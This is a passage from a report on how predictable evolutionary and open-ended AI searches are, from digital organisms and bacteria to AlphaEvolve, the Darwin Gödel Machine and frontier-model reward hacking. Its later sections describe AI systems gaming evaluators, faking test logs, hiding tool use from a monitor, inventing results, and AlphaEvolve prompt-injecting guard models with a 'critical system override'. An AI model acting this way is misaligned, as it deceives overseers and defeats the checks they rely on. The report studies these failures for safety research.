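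Taylor and Hallam (1998), in *Replaying the Tape*, ran Cosmos 19 times. Cosmos is a relative of Tierra in which self-copying programs live on a grid and must collect energy to keep running. Whenever the population reached 800, the system killed a tenth of it, mostly programs with little energy. Every run began with the same 64 programs and lasted 300,000 time steps.

Some measures, such as the age at which programs died, hardly changed in any run. Others, including the programs' length, the time they took to copy themselves and the number of different types, ended at different values in different runs. On these measures, a typical run differed significantly from a third to a half of the others. In three runs, the whole population shifted to a higher rate of errors in carrying out instructions. This brought no visible benefit, so Taylor and Hallam attribute it to chance. Someone who had done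 only three of the 19 runs would have had a nearly 60% chance of missing this shift.

They then compared how much each measure changed from one sample point to the next, and the differences between runs almost disappeared. They suggest that evolution worked in much the same way in every run, but small differences accumulated. Two people who each flip a coin 100 times, stepping left for heads and right for tails, follow the same rule and take equal steps, yet they end up about 11 steps apart on average. We could predict the size of their steps perfectly and their final positions only roughly. (With just ten sample points per run, however, the test may have missed some real differences in how the runs changed.)

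Taylor and Hallam recommend at least nine runs with different seeds. If each further run has at most a two-thirds chance of matching the first, the chance that all eight match it is at most (2/3)⁸, or about 4%. They expect this rule to hold for similar systems, but warn that programs in Cosmos hardly interacted. The programs could have sent each other messages but never evolved to do so. The rule may therefore not suit coevolution, where a chance change in one party can alter what the other has to adapt to.

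*Replaying Life's Virtual Tape* (Bundy, 2021), a dissertation on digital organisms, describes evolution as a mixture of adaptation through selection, chance through random variation, and history through inheritance. *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (Wagenaar and Adami, 2004) tried to separate the three by evolving multiple copies of digital populations and moving them to new environments. Adaptation mattered most, and history less, when the new environment was very different from the old one. If the two were similar, the populations adapted more slowly and their history mattered more. A forecaster may therefore do quite well in a very different environment by knowing which traits it favors, but in a similar one they also need to know the population's history.

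### Bacteria from the freezer

Biologists have replayed evolution with living organisms too, mostly microbes. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies. The longest-running began in 1988 with 12 identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, which researchers have grown on limited glucose for more than 65,000 generations.

All 12 populations of bacteria evolved much higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells. Helpful mutations accumulated in many of the same genes, but they were rarely the same mutations. The populations also differed considerably in how well they grew on other foods. The gains in fitness, growth and cell size were therefore more repeatable than the mutations behind them, at least in the environment where the bacteria evolved. Other experiments show a similar pattern, though with exceptions. For example, five populations of algae adapted to high carbon dioxide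 in two very different ways.

After more than 31,000 generations, one of 12 *E. coli* populations evolved the ability to use citrate as food when oxygen is present, which *E. coli* normally can't do. The growth medium had always contained citrate, and the population's numbers increased several-fold once it could use it. None of the other 11 populations had evolved this ability by generation 65,000.

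The ability might have needed only a single, extremely rare mutation, which any population could have acquired at any time, or it might have required earlier mutations that only this population had. The researchers could test this because they had frozen samples every 500 generations. They revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's past and replayed its evolution thousands of times. The ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier change had made it more likely.

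Later work showed that using citrate would have been slightly beneficial to the original bacteria, but any citrate users would have lost out to others that were rapidly getting better at using glucose. Those improvements then made the ability to use citrate harmful, until further mutations made it slightly beneficial again. By then competition from new glucose specialists had eased, and the citrate users survived long enough to improve.

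Nobody could have known in 1988 which population would evolve the ability to use citrate, or whether any would. By generation 20,000, someone with the frozen samples and enough time could have found that the population which later evolved it had become more likely to do so. So an outcome can become more predictable during a run, even if it remains unlikely.

Replays can also correct a forecast based on current fitness. In another of the 12 populations, two lineages competed, and the one with lower fitness eventually won. When researchers replayed the contest, they found that members of the winning lineage were more likely to acquire very helpful mutations.

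One replay experiment coevolved *E. coli* with a virus that infects it. The virus evolved a new way to enter the bacteria, but this depended on mutations that had occurred in the bacteria, so studying the virus alone was not enough to predict what it would do.

Blount and colleagues conclude that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives and less so among populations with long separate histories. They chose the 51 studies in their survey for variety, so the survey can't be used to reliably estimate how often outcomes repeat.

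### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

These replays differed because of random mutations. In chaotic systems, tiny differences can grow just as large without any randomness.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaos in a model of two players who learn rock-paper-scissors. Each player chooses rock, paper and scissors with certain probabilities, and gradually shifts toward whatever is working. For rock, the rule is

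rate of change of rock's share = rock's share × (rock's expected payoff − the player's average payoff)

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the second player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. The first player then expects 0.25 from paper, 0 from rock and −0.25 from scissors, and so moves toward paper. That makes scissors more attractive to the second player, which makes rock more attractive to the first. The players keep adjusting to each other and never settle at the equilibrium, where each player chooses each move a third of the time.

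If ties are worth nothing, the chase follows a regular path. When Sato and colleagues let the first player gain a little from each tie at the second player's expense, the path became chaotic from some starting points. The table shows how long a tiny difference between two starting points takes to double, in the model's units of time, based on the growth rates they report. The first player starts with 50% rock, the share of paper shown, and the rest scissors. The second player starts with the mix described above.

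| First player's starting share of paper | Ties worth 0 | Ties worth 0.25 | Ties worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No steady doubling | 14 | 11 |
| 2% | No steady doubling | 20 | 20 |
| 3% | No steady doubling | 42 | 25 |
| 4% | No steady doubling | No steady doubling | 57 |
| 5% | No steady doubling | No steady doubling | No steady doubling |

With 1% paper and ties worth 0.25, someone who knows the starting probabilities to within one part in a million can forecast the players' choices to within one part in ten for about 235 units of time. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 140 units. It may also be hard to tell whether a forecast faces this problem, because some regular paths are arbitrarily close to the chaotic ones.

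The players' average payoffs are much easier to predict. Over a long enough period, they equal the equilibrium payoffs, so with ties worth 0.25 the first player gains about 0.08 per game. We can calculate that without knowing anything about the path.

### Which learners and games are chaotic

Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, proved a much more general result about a common learning rule called multiplicative weights. Each player keeps a running total of what every move would have earned so far, and chooses moves with higher totals exponentially more often. A setting called the step size controls how strongly the totals affect the choices.

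The proof covers every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, except trivial games where each player has a move that is best whatever the opponent does. If the step size is small enough, a group of nearby starting points spreads out exponentially, at least until some of the players have almost stopped using one of their moves. The result also holds for several related learning rules, for players who use different rules from each other, for step sizes that slowly shrink, and for networks with many players.

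Cheung and Piliouras conclude that "no meaningful prediction can be made about the day-to-day behavior" of such learners, which is too strong as stated. Short-term forecasts can still work, and anyone with an exact copy of the program can repeat the run. The spreading also occurs in the running totals, which do not always affect play. Once a player's total for one move is far ahead, doubling the lead makes almost no difference, because the player already chooses that move nearly every time. Play averaged over time also still approaches an equilibrium, as researchers have known for decades.

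*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) reports simulations of larger games, in which two players had 50 possible moves each and the payoffs were drawn at random. The players' strategies tended to settle down if one player's gains were close to the other's losses and both players quickly forgot past payoffs. If the two players' payoffs were unrelated and the players had long memories, the strategies often kept changing, sometimes in regular cycles and sometimes chaotically. In the most complicated cases, a player would almost stop using a move for a long time and then suddenly use it heavily.

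The two papers study different learners, which can make their results on games where one side's gain is the other's loss seem to conflict. The learners in Cheung and Piliouras's proof never forget a payoff, while the ones that settled down in Galla and Farmer's simulations forgot quickly.

Galla and Farmer could also estimate in advance where the boundary between settling and not settling would lie. For a given relationship between the players' payoffs, the boundary depends mainly on how fast the players forget relative to how strongly past success affects their choices. So a forecaster may be able to say that a pair of learners will probably behave chaotically, but not what they will do next. This forecast is less reliable near the boundary, where the outcome depends more on the particular payoffs.

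Other studies have found more conditions that matter:

- **More players.** Ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with ties worth nothing, is not chaotic with two players. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) found chaos when three players each played both of the others. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated that in games with very many moves, the range of settings in which learning settles down shrinks toward nothing as the number of players grows.
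- **Faster learning.** In an example from *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, a population settled down at low learning rates and became unstable or chaotic at higher ones.
- **Mistakes.** Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, found that occasional errors by the players could lead to chaos in some versions of the game but suppress it in others.

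Developers choose some of these conditions, such as the learning rate. They can also choose learning rules designed to converge, which work for some games. But the finding about the number of agents is worrying for open-ended systems, because many of them contain large populations.

All these models describe players with a fixed list of moves and simple formulas for updating their choices. The theorems don't cover the hide-and-seek agents, which were neural networks with a vast range of possible behavior. Their training may well have been chaotic in its details, but the same stages still appeared in the same order.

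### How coevolution usually goes wrong

Some failures are so common in coevolution that developers can expect them before a run starts, even though they can't predict when they will happen.

One recurring pattern is cycling through the same few strategies. In another version of their game, Sato and colleagues gave one player slightly more for a tie than the other lost. The players then moved from mostly rock to mostly paper to mostly scissors, always in that order. They stayed with each move for longer as time went on, but the increases were irregular. Someone watching them play paper could confidently predict that scissors would come next, but not when. In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, groups of people who played a version of rock-paper-scissors for many players also fell into stable cycles.

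Cycling is easy to mistake for progress because each new champion beats the last one. A simple way to detect it is to keep old versions and play the new ones against them. In Core War, training against more past champions also made cycles much rarer.

In another common failure, one side gets so far ahead that the other stops learning. Suppose a weak player wins 1% of its games and a mutation doubles that to 2%. If the search tests each candidate in 50 games, the improved player still has a 36% chance of losing them all and looking no better than the others. If the stronger side can't be beaten at all, every candidate scores zero and the search has no basis for choosing among them. The level designer that walls off the goal is an extreme case, and PAIRED's second agent is there to prevent it.

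The timing is hard to predict because it depends on when one side happens to find a tactic the other can't counter. It can also be hard to tell whether the contest is over, as it was in hide-and-seek during the long stretch before box surfing appeared. But developers can watch for a score that stays near 0 or 100% and step in when they see one.

### Forking a run

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a direct test of how much an open-ended search depends on accidents. Researchers would run the search for a while, copy its complete state, and continue the copies independently with different random seeds. Any differences between the copies must have arisen after the split. The frozen bacteria allowed much the same experiment, but a computer can save its state at any moment and copy it exactly.

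With POET, for example, researchers could save all the courses and walkers at round 20,000 and run ten copies to round 40,000. They could then compare the number of new courses solved, the kinds of obstacles on them and the exact shapes of the ground. These measures correspond roughly to the result, the kind and the method. The copies might match closely on one measure and hardly at all on another.

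If researchers forked ten separate runs in the same way, they could estimate how much the earlier history mattered. Suppose the number of courses solved varies between copies of the same run with a standard deviation of 5, while the averages of the ten runs vary with a standard deviation of 15. History before the fork would account for about 15² / (15² + 5²), or 90%, of the variation. They could fork at several rounds to find out when the outcome became hard to change.

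The results would help test all three views of surprise. If copies solved similar numbers of courses in different ways, that would support the view that results are predictable but methods are not. If they all found the same flaw in the simulator, the surprise would come from the setup, and anyone could expect it next time. If even the kinds of behavior kept diverging, that would be much better evidence for deep unpredictability than a single strange run. Sheth and colleagues expect something like this divergence. They write that small changes can cascade and quickly send an open-ended system down a different path.

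When Ecoffet and colleagues made the proposal in 2020, they knew of the experiments by Taylor and Hallam and by Wagenaar and Adami, but said such work had not yet covered recent open-ended algorithms or safety. The later Core War runs by Kumar and colleagues come close to what was proposed, but those runs differed from the beginning, so they can't show how much of a run's outcome is already settled halfway through.

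A forked run would be least informative about rare behavior. If a behavior occurs in 5% of continuations, ten copies have a 60% chance of missing it, and it would take 59 copies to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The citrate researchers could run thousands of replays because bacteria are cheap to grow. A developer with a large AI system could probably run far fewer, and might care most about a dangerous behavior that occurs in one run in a thousand.

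## Whether surprises continue when a language model drives the search

Most of the searches described so far changed their candidates at random, but in many newer systems a language model writes the changes. Its training data contain a lot of human code, so it tends to try what a programmer might try, which could make the search easier to predict. But those data also describe software tests and the ways people get around them.

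### How AlphaEvolve works

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is one of the best-documented systems of this kind. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, used it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

A user gives AlphaEvolve a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs each program and scores it. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs, a language model writes altered versions of them, and the evaluator scores the new versions. High scorers become parents in later rounds.

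A search that bred only from its best program could get stuck on variations of one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve balances scores against variety. The system can keep separate populations, called islands, or use MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

In most of the mathematical experiments, the evolved program was itself a search method. It had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, so one slow call to the language model could start a fast search through millions of candidates. Mathematicians could check the objects these programs found, even though the programs were often hard to interpret.

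One task was to place as many points as possible on a 64-by-64 grid so that no three of them form an isosceles triangle. The record was 110. Earlier researchers had guessed from smaller grids that 112 was possible, but found no example in months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, after Georgiev and colleagues told it that the best arrangement was probably almost symmetrical, with most points near the edge. The discovery is valid, since a computer can check every triangle, but people had predicted the number and part of the pattern.

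In certain finite spaces, AlphaEvolve also found slightly smaller Kakeya sets, which are sets that contain a line in every direction. Another AI system wrote a computer-checkable proof for one of the three-dimensional constructions. The four-dimensional construction turned out to involve elliptic curves, which nobody had put into the setup. It was close to a published construction that the team had not given AlphaEvolve, though the published one may have been in the language model's training data.

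On a related problem, AlphaEvolve immediately started finding better constructions when the user simply told it that a much better one existed. To forecast its results, someone would therefore need to know what the user had told it as well as how the search worked.

### Loopholes in the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the setup. For example, if an evaluator is meant to ensure that a function is never negative but checks only certain points, a program can score well with a function that is negative between them.

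The team designed several evaluators to block such tricks. In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to build a polygon in which every corner was equally far from at least four others. Corners that almost coincide can make distances look equal, so the score penalized very short sides. In another, it had to make infinitely long cylinders touch each other. It could have exploited rounding errors by making nearly parallel cylinders meet extremely far away, so the evaluator required them to meet inside a fixed cube. These tricks rely on rounding or approximate checks, and someone setting up a new geometry problem could prepare for them.

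Other loopholes came from the choice of test cases. The team asked for a way to tile square grids of every size but scored programs only on sizes that were perfect squares, such as 25 or 36. AlphaEvolve found a program that produced the best tiling for those sizes but gave inconsistent results on others. The obvious remedy would be to score programs on other sizes too.

Strange cases arose when the evaluator itself contained language models. In a guessing game, evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. For a penalty, they could see its value at a point or question an "oracle", a cheap language model that knew the function and was told not to reveal it. Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones phrased the question so that the oracle sometimes repeated the formula in its answer. The team fixed this by allowing only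 "yes" or "no" and treating any other answer as "yes". The oracle still often answered incorrectly, but the evolved program did better than one that couldn't ask questions.

The other game was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors, which hid $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and one was truthful only about a particular door. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door. AlphaEvolve found a perfect strategy within minutes, but the strategy earned only $83 on average because the cheap models playing the guards misunderstood its complicated questions.

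Clearer wording raised this to $94. AlphaEvolve's output then included the note "we attack the framework of the simulation itself", which proposed prompt injection, meaning giving a language model text that overrides its instructions. The final version, which announced a "critical system override" and told the guard to answer truthfully, earned $110 every time.

The researchers report no fix for this case. By the earlier criteria for sorting surprises, it depended on a faulty simulator, because perfect guards would have understood the honest questions and ignored the override. AlphaEvolve therefore cheated to get a score that its honest strategy should already have received, which is unusual among the cases in this report.

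Finding the right evaluator can take far longer than running the search. Georgiev and colleagues usually prepared a problem in a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide it toward valid solutions.

### An agent that rewrites itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar loop to coding agents that edit their own code. The search began with one agent, which used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picked a parent from its archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring. It used logs of the parent's attempts at test problems to propose a new feature, and the parent added that feature to a copy of its own code. The copy joined the archive if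 it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first. It had gained the ability to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts and choose the best. A software engineer could well have suggested these changes. The sequence of agents that led to them was harder to predict, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents. Versions of the system without the archive or without self-modification made less progress.

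The system's best-known surprise is that an agent faked using a tool. It wrote a log showing passing tests that it had never run, and later treated the log as evidence that its code worked. Sakana AI's own account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, presents this as reward hacking. According to the paper's appendix, however, Claude tended to imitate tool use in plain text when its input became very long, so the behavior did not have to originate in the evolutionary search.

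Zhang and colleagues then asked the system to stop the faking. They marked each genuine use of a tool with special text and checked whether the model's own writing imitated those marks. Agents could score up to 2. Node 96 reached 1.67 with methods such as removing invented tool results from the output. Node 114 scored 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it had stopped recording the marks, so the check found no imitations even though the problem remained.

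The researchers had instructed the agents not to change the marks and had hidden the checking code from them. Such hacks were more frequent when agents could see that code, so hiding it helped but did not prevent all of them. Sakana AI says the team caught the problem quickly because the archive records every change. A more secure design would log tool use outside the code that agents can edit.

### The CUDA kernels

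Sakana had a more embarrassing surprise in February 2025, when it announced the AI CUDA Engineer. It used evolution and language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The company claimed speedups as high as 10 to 100 times over the standard kernels in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library.

The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined the kernels and found that some bypassed the correctness check by exploiting the way Sakana's evaluation code handled memory. Other outsiders could not reproduce the claimed speeds. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company, which had already published the results, then acknowledged the exploit. Anyone who had tried the kernels in a real program could have found that the speedups were false without understanding the exploit.

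Another kernel-writing project shows that fixing one shortcut can lead to another. *Kevin* (2025) reports that in early experiments a small model often copied the PyTorch code it was supposed to replace. The researchers switched to a stronger model, but it sometimes rewrote only the easy operations and left the important ones to PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any answer that still used PyTorch's functions for such operations.

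### Newer systems

The successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine differ in what they let agents change. In the original, agents could not alter the archive or how the system chose parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates agents by their whole family lines. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents edit the procedure that generates their next modifications. *Sol-H3* (2026), a system for speeding up an AI model, instead fixes in advance what the model must compute. Its agents may change how the computation runs but cannot, for instance, speed it up by skipping steps.

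*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², a system in which one agent rewrites the code of another. The second agent improves programs using scores it can see, but the system keeps a rewrite only if the rewritten agent's programs do better on hidden data. In an eight-day run, the system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the final agent outscored one that engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs also brought improvements, though the system accepted only two rewrites in one and four in the other.

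On separate kernel-writing tasks, the share of kernels whose measured speedup failed to carry over to realistic use fell from 55% with the first agent to 32% with the last. The researchers had not selected for this change and were struck by it. But there were only 38 test cases, so the number of failures fell from 21 to 12. The drop is also less surprising than it first appears, because selection on hidden data favors agents whose solutions work beyond the visible tests. The final agent's prompts also included a reminder to the language model that hidden data would decide the score.

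AIDE² also repaired a broken evaluator. One scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed, and the final agent added a small patch to prevent this. The researchers note that the system repaired the flaw rather than exploiting it, but the flaw lowered scores, so the repair would have raised them. An agent that can patch its evaluator for good reasons might also be able to disable it, as node 114 did.

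In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied more systematically what such searches repeat. They collected 121 runs from four systems related to AlphaEvolve and chose 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score. For each, they gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but in the median case the new programs recovered 76% of the original score. This fits the view that results are easier to predict than methods, though an exact match is a strict test that a program fails if even one variable is renamed.

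Scores on visible tests predicted scores on hidden tests less reliably. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs for one programming-contest problem on the contest's private tests, one system gained about 1,600 rating points. Another system lost about as many, even though its public score had risen.

### Simulated societies

Researchers also look for unplanned behavior by putting many language-model agents in one simulated world. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, published in September 2026, describes Emergence World, which was built by the company Emergence. The world has more than 40 virtual environments and gives agents live real-world news and weather. Most tests of AI agents last hours or days, but these simulations can run for weeks or months. Some agents went on crime sprees, which the company's researchers say happened because the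 models had enough time to develop distinct personalities and behaviors.

Time doesn't explain why the agents turned to crime rather than some other behavior, though it may have been necessary. The rules of a world determine whether agents can steal and whether they gain from it. A prompt that stresses survival could make theft more likely, and some models may be more prone to it than others. To separate these causes, researchers would have to change the prompt, the rules and the model one at a time.

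Researchers would also need several runs of each version, because a difference between single runs of two models could be due to chance. Worlds started a week apart receive different live news, so researchers could record one week's news and use it in every run. Without such comparisons, a crime wave shows what one combination of model, prompt and rules can produce, but not what language models generally do when left together.

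### Old tricks and new ones

Many surprises in these systems have close counterparts in classical digital evolution:

| What went wrong | Classical case | Case with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates interfered with the scoring | A GenProg program deleted the files of correct answers | Some CUDA kernels avoided the correctness check |
| The test cases were too narrow | Networks alternated between eating and not eating | The tiling program was reliable only for perfect squares |
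| The population got around a monitor | Ofria's organisms stopped copying when they recognized a test | Node 114 stopped recording tool use |

The attack on the guards is the least familiar, because it worked by giving another model instructions. Earlier systems sometimes fooled a human or a trained model that judged them, but not with written arguments.

Language models may also reach an exploit in fewer steps. Ofria's organisms needed many generations of small mutations to evade his test, while node 114's lineage needed two modifications. A random mutation can change only a little code without breaking the program, but a language model can rewrite a whole logging system at once and keep the program working.

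Readable code makes some of these tricks easier to catch. AlphaEvolve's notes included an explicit proposal to attack the guards. But when node 114 removed the marks, the comment in its code was "Use structured format instead of text markers", which sounds like routine tidying. A reviewer who trusted the comment would have missed the problem. Readable code also helps little if nobody reads it carefully, as with the CUDA kernels, or if there is too much of it. Srikanth and colleagues say that their final agents are complex and hard to interpret, and that they don't know which parts matter.

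Language models learn from human work, and this does seem to make many of their changes more foreseeable. The Darwin Gödel Machine's new tools were conventional, and AIDE²'s final agent chose among strategies with a method published in 2002. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the most common kind of edit was adjusting numbers in the program. When they took 15 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numbers with a standard method, 13 matched or beat the best score of the whole run. Many of the exploits were conventional too, such as copying the reference code. But Sakana could not have worked out which line of memory-handling code to fix just from knowing that a model might attack the evaluator.

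### Whether better models bring fewer surprises

The evidence so far is mixed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building 30 pieces of software, from a small data reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. Every model did almost perfectly on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden scores, but even the strongest had one. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, although some of it may be ordinary mistakes. One clear exploit was a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs.

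The gap also grew with the size of the task. Near the top of the range, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code required. If a better model reduced the gap by 10 points, a task about 2.3 times as large could cancel the gain. This estimate is rough because task size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Since people tend to give better models larger tasks, surprises could become more frequent overall even if they became rarer on any given task.

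Longer searches can have a similar effect. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the share of optimizations that improved the visible score without improving the real one rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Asking agents to criticize their own work reduced the problem in some kernel-writing tests but not reliably elsewhere. The opposite trend in AIDE² may be compatible with these results, because that system chose its agents by hidden scores.

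A good test would run old and new models on the same tasks, with the same evaluator and number of steps, and repeat each run with many seeds. Before the runs, forecasters would write down the strategies they expected. Researchers would then count valid but unexpected solutions separately from exploits, because a better model could produce more valid surprises and fewer exploits. They should also repeat the comparison on the largest tasks each model can handle, which is closer to how people would use the models.

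People could notice fewer exploits even as cheating becomes more common. Suppose an older model cheats in 15% of runs and reviewers catch 90% of those cases, while a newer model cheats in 20% of runs and reviewers catch half. The recorded rate would fall from 13.5% to 10%. To measure how much reviewers miss, researchers could plant loopholes in the evaluator and secretly log every time a program uses one.

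## Whether surprises in toy worlds foretell the behavior of frontier AI

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine run language models inside an evolutionary search, so it isn't very surprising that they had some of the same problems as earlier evolutionary searches. Most people use frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, in other ways, such as to write software or carry out tasks on a computer. We now have enough evidence about frontier systems to check whether anyone could have learned about them from toy worlds, such as those where simulated swimmers twitched and hide-and-seek agents surfed on boxes.

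### The cases for and against transfer

Developers train frontier models much as researchers trained the toy agents, by raising a score that only partly captures what they want. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual setup for coding, in which the model receives a past version of a software project and a description of a problem, and earns a reward if its changes pass hidden tests. Training then strengthens whatever passed, whether it was a real repair or a trick, which is also why Sims's swimmers learned to twitch.

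One case from OpenAI closely resembles those in the classical collections. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a reward model (a network that scores outputs during training) that gave higher scores to outputs mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures. Their outputs then became training data for new models, and several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively.

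Sheth and colleagues place language-model agents with lasting memory on a continuum between fixed models and fully open-ended systems, and expect these agents to pose some of the same risks as open-ended systems, in weaker form.

One argument against transfer is that the toy agents lacked knowledge and abilities that frontier models have. The hide-and-seek agents began with random settings, could do little except move, grab and lock, and had no information about what their designers wanted. A frontier model has learned from vast amounts of human writing, so it can infer fairly well what people mean when they ask it to fix a bug. Developers can tell it not to cheat, ask it afterward what it did, and often read its reasoning. If toy agents cheated because they had no representation of the task's purpose, a system that has one might behave quite differently.

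Tests of these differences have been only partly reassuring. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that models sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. When asked about it later, they described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Instructions help, but not reliably. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that telling models not to exploit particular features of a task substantially reduced specification gaming but didn't eliminate it. In one test that MIRI reports, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a prompt that asked for only the methods the designer likely intended.

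Some frontier models show their reasoning in readable text, which makes them easier to inspect than the toy systems. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploits by such models. One model, told to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy, reasoned that time was short and that it could make up plausible figures. Nobody could have read such a plan in a hide-and-seek agent's network. But the other 28% of exploits had no explicit rationale.

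A model's knowledge of human practice can also help it cheat. Gui describes a run in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tried to fix a difficult bug in Linux. It reasoned that people who build benchmarks often copy a whole project and rewind it to an earlier date, so the real fix might still be somewhere in the files. GenProg's search found its answer files by chance, whereas this model could guess that an answer might exist because it knew how people make tests.

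### How often frontier models game their tests

Published rates vary widely, mostly because evaluators count different things. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data or searching logs, that they could do honestly or by a shortcut. AISI gave models cybersecurity tasks, in which they had to find a hidden string by hacking within set limits, and counted attempts to go outside those limits. The Decoder gives its rates for each model.

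Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated judge that sampled training episodes and flagged those in which cheating had earned a reward. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post that its author calls "very tentative", reports results from an unfinished benchmark that gives models opportunities to cheat.

| Test | What it counted | Rates |
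|---|---|---|
| Thaman, May 2026 | Runs with an exploit | GPT-4o 0.9%, o1 6.8%, o3 11.8%; Claude 3.7 Sonnet 3.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 0%; DeepSeek-V3 0.6%, DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9% |
| AISI, July 2026 | Runs with an attempt to cheat | GPT-5.4 14.1%, GPT-5.5 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%; Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, Claude Mythos Preview 7.8% |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Training episodes with rewarded cheating | Earlier Claude models 0.12% to 0.44%; Mythos 5.1 about 0.06% |
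| peralice, November 2026 | Runs with cheating | Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%; Claude Fable 5.2 about 10% |

Rates from different rows are not comparable. Anthropic flagged attempts to cheat in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes in the training environments that recent models shared, so attempts were far more common than rewarded cheating. The prompt can matter as much as whether a rate counts attempts or only rewarded cheating. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), language models played a small game and could cheat by editing its files. OpenAI's o1 did so 17.5% of the time on average across six prompts, but the rate ranged from 0% with an ordinary prompt to 63% with one labeled "creative".

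Whether newer models cheat more depends on the developer. In Thaman's tests, the rate rose steeply from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to o3, released in 2025. AISI's rates for OpenAI's three later models are roughly level. GPT-5.4 had 475 runs, and if the others had about as many, the differences among the three could easily be due to chance. Yet on a different set of tasks, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those three, than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software.

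Measured rates of misbehavior in Anthropic's models have mostly fallen. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's April 2026 system card, reports a hacking rate of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Opus 4.6. In the shared training environments, the share of episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done fell from 0.59% for Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. METR cautions that if future models show less visible misbehavior, this may be partly because they have learned to avoid detection.

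Gui found a similar split between developers. The study gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, with no network access and no trace of the later fixes. At least one model looked for the answer on 18 of the tasks, but Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did. Some of the actions Gui counted, such as listing installed software, can be ordinary engineering, so the true amount of cheating is probably lower than the count.

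Training seems to explain much of the difference between models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, using eight settings. In one, a customer-service agent could improve its ratings by not sending angry customers the rating link. All four models cheated more after the training, by between 32% and 170%. The average rise was 301% in coding settings, which resemble the training tasks, and 43% elsewhere. Before the training, however, some of the models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

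### Scoring what people inferred from toy cases

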